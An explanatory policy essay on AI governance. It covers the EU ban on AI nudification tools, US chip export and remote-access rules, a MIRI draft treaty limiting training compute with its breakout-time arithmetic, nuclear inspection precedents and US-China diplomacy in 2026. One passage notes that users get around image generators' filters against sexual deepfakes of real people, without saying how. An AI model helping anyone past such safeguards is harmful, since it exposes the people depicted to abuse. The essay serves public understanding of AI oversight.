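The ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also applies to general chatbots. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly does so and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

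Someone will have to decide how effective these measures must be. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that users can get around their filters. A ban that required perfect filters would outlaw most image generators, but Grok could have continued after a token change if any filter were enough. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

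Open-weight models raise another problem of fairness. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making their developers liable for every misuse by strangers could discourage research and leave the market to a few large companies. Koever explains that, under the compromise, a person who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result. The rule is fair, but that person may be anonymous and live outside the EU.

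Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and some are not ready. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites a day after the ban began.

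Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. For X, existing law was probably enough, and the Commission has not finished using it. The new ban adds more against websites that make the images but are not large platforms. Their owners are the hardest to find and fine, so the Commission is turning to the companies that send them customers. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

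## Chip controls and treaty proposals for developers who refuse

Most of the authorities described so far had power over a developer because it needed something from them, such as a research grant, a building permit or access to customers. A developer that sells nothing in Europe or California, and whose own government protects it, may need none of these things. It could ignore a fine from Brussels or an injunction from San Francisco, but it would still need chips.

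### Why chips give governments leverage

To train a frontier model, a developer usually needs thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory these chips need. A government that controls any of these steps can deny chips to a developer it has no other power over.

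Large data centres are also hard to hide. A centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Sixteen of the chips use about as much electricity as two electric showers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

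Most plans for dealing with a developer who refuses to cooperate begin with hardware, because chips have to be shipped, housed and cooled, while a developer can send an algorithm or a model's weights across a border in minutes.

### What American export controls do now

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those from TSMC.

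In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, moving them from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. An exporter can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

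In November BIS also tightened its rules on remote access to computing power. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if shipping them to China would have required a licence.

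The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

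These controls depend mainly on where a company is based, not on how carefully it develops AI. A Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards needs a licence, while an American one that ignores its own safety framework can buy as many chips as it can afford. One reason BIS gives for its policy is to preserve American "technological superiority". The controls are good evidence that a government can restrict the supply of chips, but they don't yet punish anyone for developing AI dangerously.

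Chip controls also do little about models that already exist. The November rule formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its planned controls on exporting certain model weights.

### Chips that reach China anyway

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps a complete record of where chips go after their first sale. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

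People who deliberately break the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. How well that deters them depends on their chance of getting caught, and the agency's record is in dispute. House Democrats have asked for documents to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips that may have been diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

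Even leaky controls raise a buyer's costs and make it harder to assemble a large, reliable cluster. But they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. If Chinese factories catch up, Washington will lose most of its leverage, and any limit on Chinese developers will need Beijing's consent.

### Registers, location checks and inspections

Researchers have proposed four main ways to find out where chips are and what they are doing.

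| Check | What exists now | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales and licence records, but no international register | Who owns the chips and where they should be |
| Location verification | Optional software from Nvidia | Roughly where a chip is |
| Reports from cloud companies | Customer checks required by some export licences | Who rents chips, and how many |
| Inspection of data centres | Visits to some foreign buyers, but no international inspection of AI training | Whether the chips are there and, with further tools, what they are doing |

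Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could do this. The check could show that a chip sold to a buyer in one country had moved to another, but not whether its owner was training a forbidden model.

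Cloud companies know more about how customers use their chips than chip sellers do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a powerful AI model. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Such reports would not cover a developer that trained models on its own chips.

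An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. One proposal would have the operator declare every job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on chips they trust and compare the results. Another would limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

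Engineers could also build monitoring into the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to make this monitoring secure against a capable government trying to avoid detection. They found no significant progress in the following year. Until such chips exist, they think inspectors need continuing physical access.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, combine these checks in a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty would therefore stop every country from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe.

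Others had drafted similar treaties, including *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The MIRI proposal explains in more detail how to check compliance, though *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which would at first have no other members. Both would have to agree to any new measure. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

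The agreement would set three main limits on training:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A developer that wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.
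- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

Under the draft, training below 10^22 operations would need no permission. The technical body could allow larger projects for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much computing as the draft would permit.

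Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary, and register the location, type and number of chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips, but if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

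New chips would enter the system at the factory. Countries in the agreement could buy them under supervision, while countries outside it would normally get none. This would give a reluctant government a reason to join if it can't make its own chips.

Under the draft, a government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a violator, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work by other means. In practice that could mean sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike. Nobody would have to prove the violator's intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

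### How long a violator would need

The size of the clusters that must be registered makes sense only in relation to the limits on training. Suppose each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's top speed in a standard number format. The time needed is:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 per second)

By this calculation, 16 chips would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to perform 10^24 operations. The table also includes 758 chips, the number at which the new American rule on remote access applies.

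| Chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 758 | 38 days | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, instead of five, because they assume a faster, less precise number format and chips running at half their top speed. On either estimate, a single hidden cluster of this size would take years to break the limit. A hundred of them could do it in a few weeks if someone managed to link them, which is why the draft also restricts networking and requires sales to be tracked.

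The bottom row shows a bigger problem. A government that left the agreement and expelled the inspectors could take over a registered data centre with 100,000 chips, break the main limit the same day and reach 10^26 operations within a month. Sanctions rarely work that fast. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place may make this "breakout" time too short. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and are optimistic that close monitoring and governments willing to act would be enough.

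### When a violator needs less computing

These times assume that training methods stay the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency were cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that continued, the computing needed after t years would be:

C × (1/6)^t

where C is the amount needed today. A model that now takes 10^26 operations would take less than 10^24 in a little over two and a half years, so a developer could train it without breaking the main limit. California's threshold of 10^26 has the same weakness: Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less.

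The limit on chips would go out of date just as quickly. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower it from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year, and to less than half a chip after two. They would then be inspecting ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, under which this would still happen, but later.

They propose restricting the research that produces the gains. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and watch for unfamiliar methods in approved training. This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea at home on paper, where inspectors have no chips to count. Governments have restricted research on nuclear weapons for decades, but that work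 had few civilian uses, while the methods behind chatbots are also used in thousands of ordinary products.

Some evidence suggests that small violators would benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the biggest gains appear only when developers train at large scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower. Testing new methods also takes chips, so a strict limit on computing might slow the research too, though it is hard to say by how much.

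Published weights are a more immediate problem. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and people around the world had downloaded many of them. No treaty could recall those copies. The draft focuses on preventing large modifications, but at the speed assumed above, 16 unregistered chips could reach its limit of 10^23 operations in six months.

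Scher and colleagues wrote that governments had to stop before anyone trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a system existed, governments would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks suggests this point may be close. Its weights are not public, but if a similar model's weights became public, a limit on new training would not stop people from using it.

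### What nuclear inspections achieved

Supporters of a treaty often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. The related Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970. This record is good evidence that rival governments can accept inspectors in places they consider sensitive.

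North Korea's case shows how little inspectors can do once they have detected a breach. The IAEA began inspections there in 1992, and its samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board found it in breach and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994 under a deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed in 2002, it expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

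The inspectors were right, and diplomacy may have delayed the programme by years, but nobody stopped it. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than 13 years after the board's finding, whereas the violator in the arithmetic above would need one month. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to decide in advance how to respond in the first few days after a breach.

Military force is faster, but it can end the inspections that reveal a threat. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. Governments can also attack on bad intelligence. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Two weeks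 earlier, the head of the IAEA had reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

A strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues hope that a credible threat would make attacks unnecessary, and their draft agreement includes a process for settling disputes first. The case for accepting the remaining danger depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. A government that put the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably fear the strike more.

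Inspecting AI would be harder in some ways than inspecting nuclear plants. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes years later, but a chip looks the same whichever model it has trained. A country could also copy a dangerous model for the price of a few hard drives, while each additional bomb would require more plutonium.

### Who would control the inspectors

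An organisation that could see inside every large data centre would have a lot of power. It would hold commercial secrets and lists of researchers, and some versions of the plan would let its Council switch off chips remotely. The United States and China, which would be in charge, would also decide which other countries got access to advanced AI. India or France might not regard that veto over their laboratories as a neutral safety measure.

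Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. To protect against government abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit.

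The Council approves challenge inspections, and the draft requires its members to agree on any new measure, so either founder, the United States or China, could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies to watch the other. The treaty would probably work best against countries that both powers wanted to stop.

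### Diplomacy in autumn 2026

In 2025 Scher and colleagues conceded that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement, so they proposed building up to it in stages, starting with openness and measures to increase trust. The United States and China have taken some small steps in that direction. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

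Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

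That same month, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop these companies from getting around existing controls through other countries. Washington could offer to relax these limits in return for inspections, much as the MIRI draft offers chips to countries that join. But Chinese officials may conclude that any American proposal on chips is meant to keep China behind.

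Some developers' leaders now want common limits too. In an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, OpenAI's chief executive suggested that a safety pact among AI companies might be coming. The White House Accord followed 17 days later. On 30 November, the day Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, Altman went further and said that the world needs "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He would raise the limits as safety measures improved, and he still thinks it imperative to build smarter AI.

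A limit on an AI's intelligence would match the danger better than a limit on computing power, but it would be much harder to check. Like the lawmakers who set compute thresholds, Scher and colleagues settled for limiting computing power because a model's abilities are hard to predict. Testing a finished model would come too late, since the agreement is meant to stop anyone from building it.

Britain made the most specific diplomatic proposal of the autumn, also on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would have four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the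 risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the governments of most frontier developers. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and none of the four aims includes a penalty. A government that wanted to protect a reckless developer could sign the compact and still refuse to let the experts in.

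Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for waiting is that a law in one country might only drive developers elsewhere. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require outside checks on it without waiting for the United States or China to agree.
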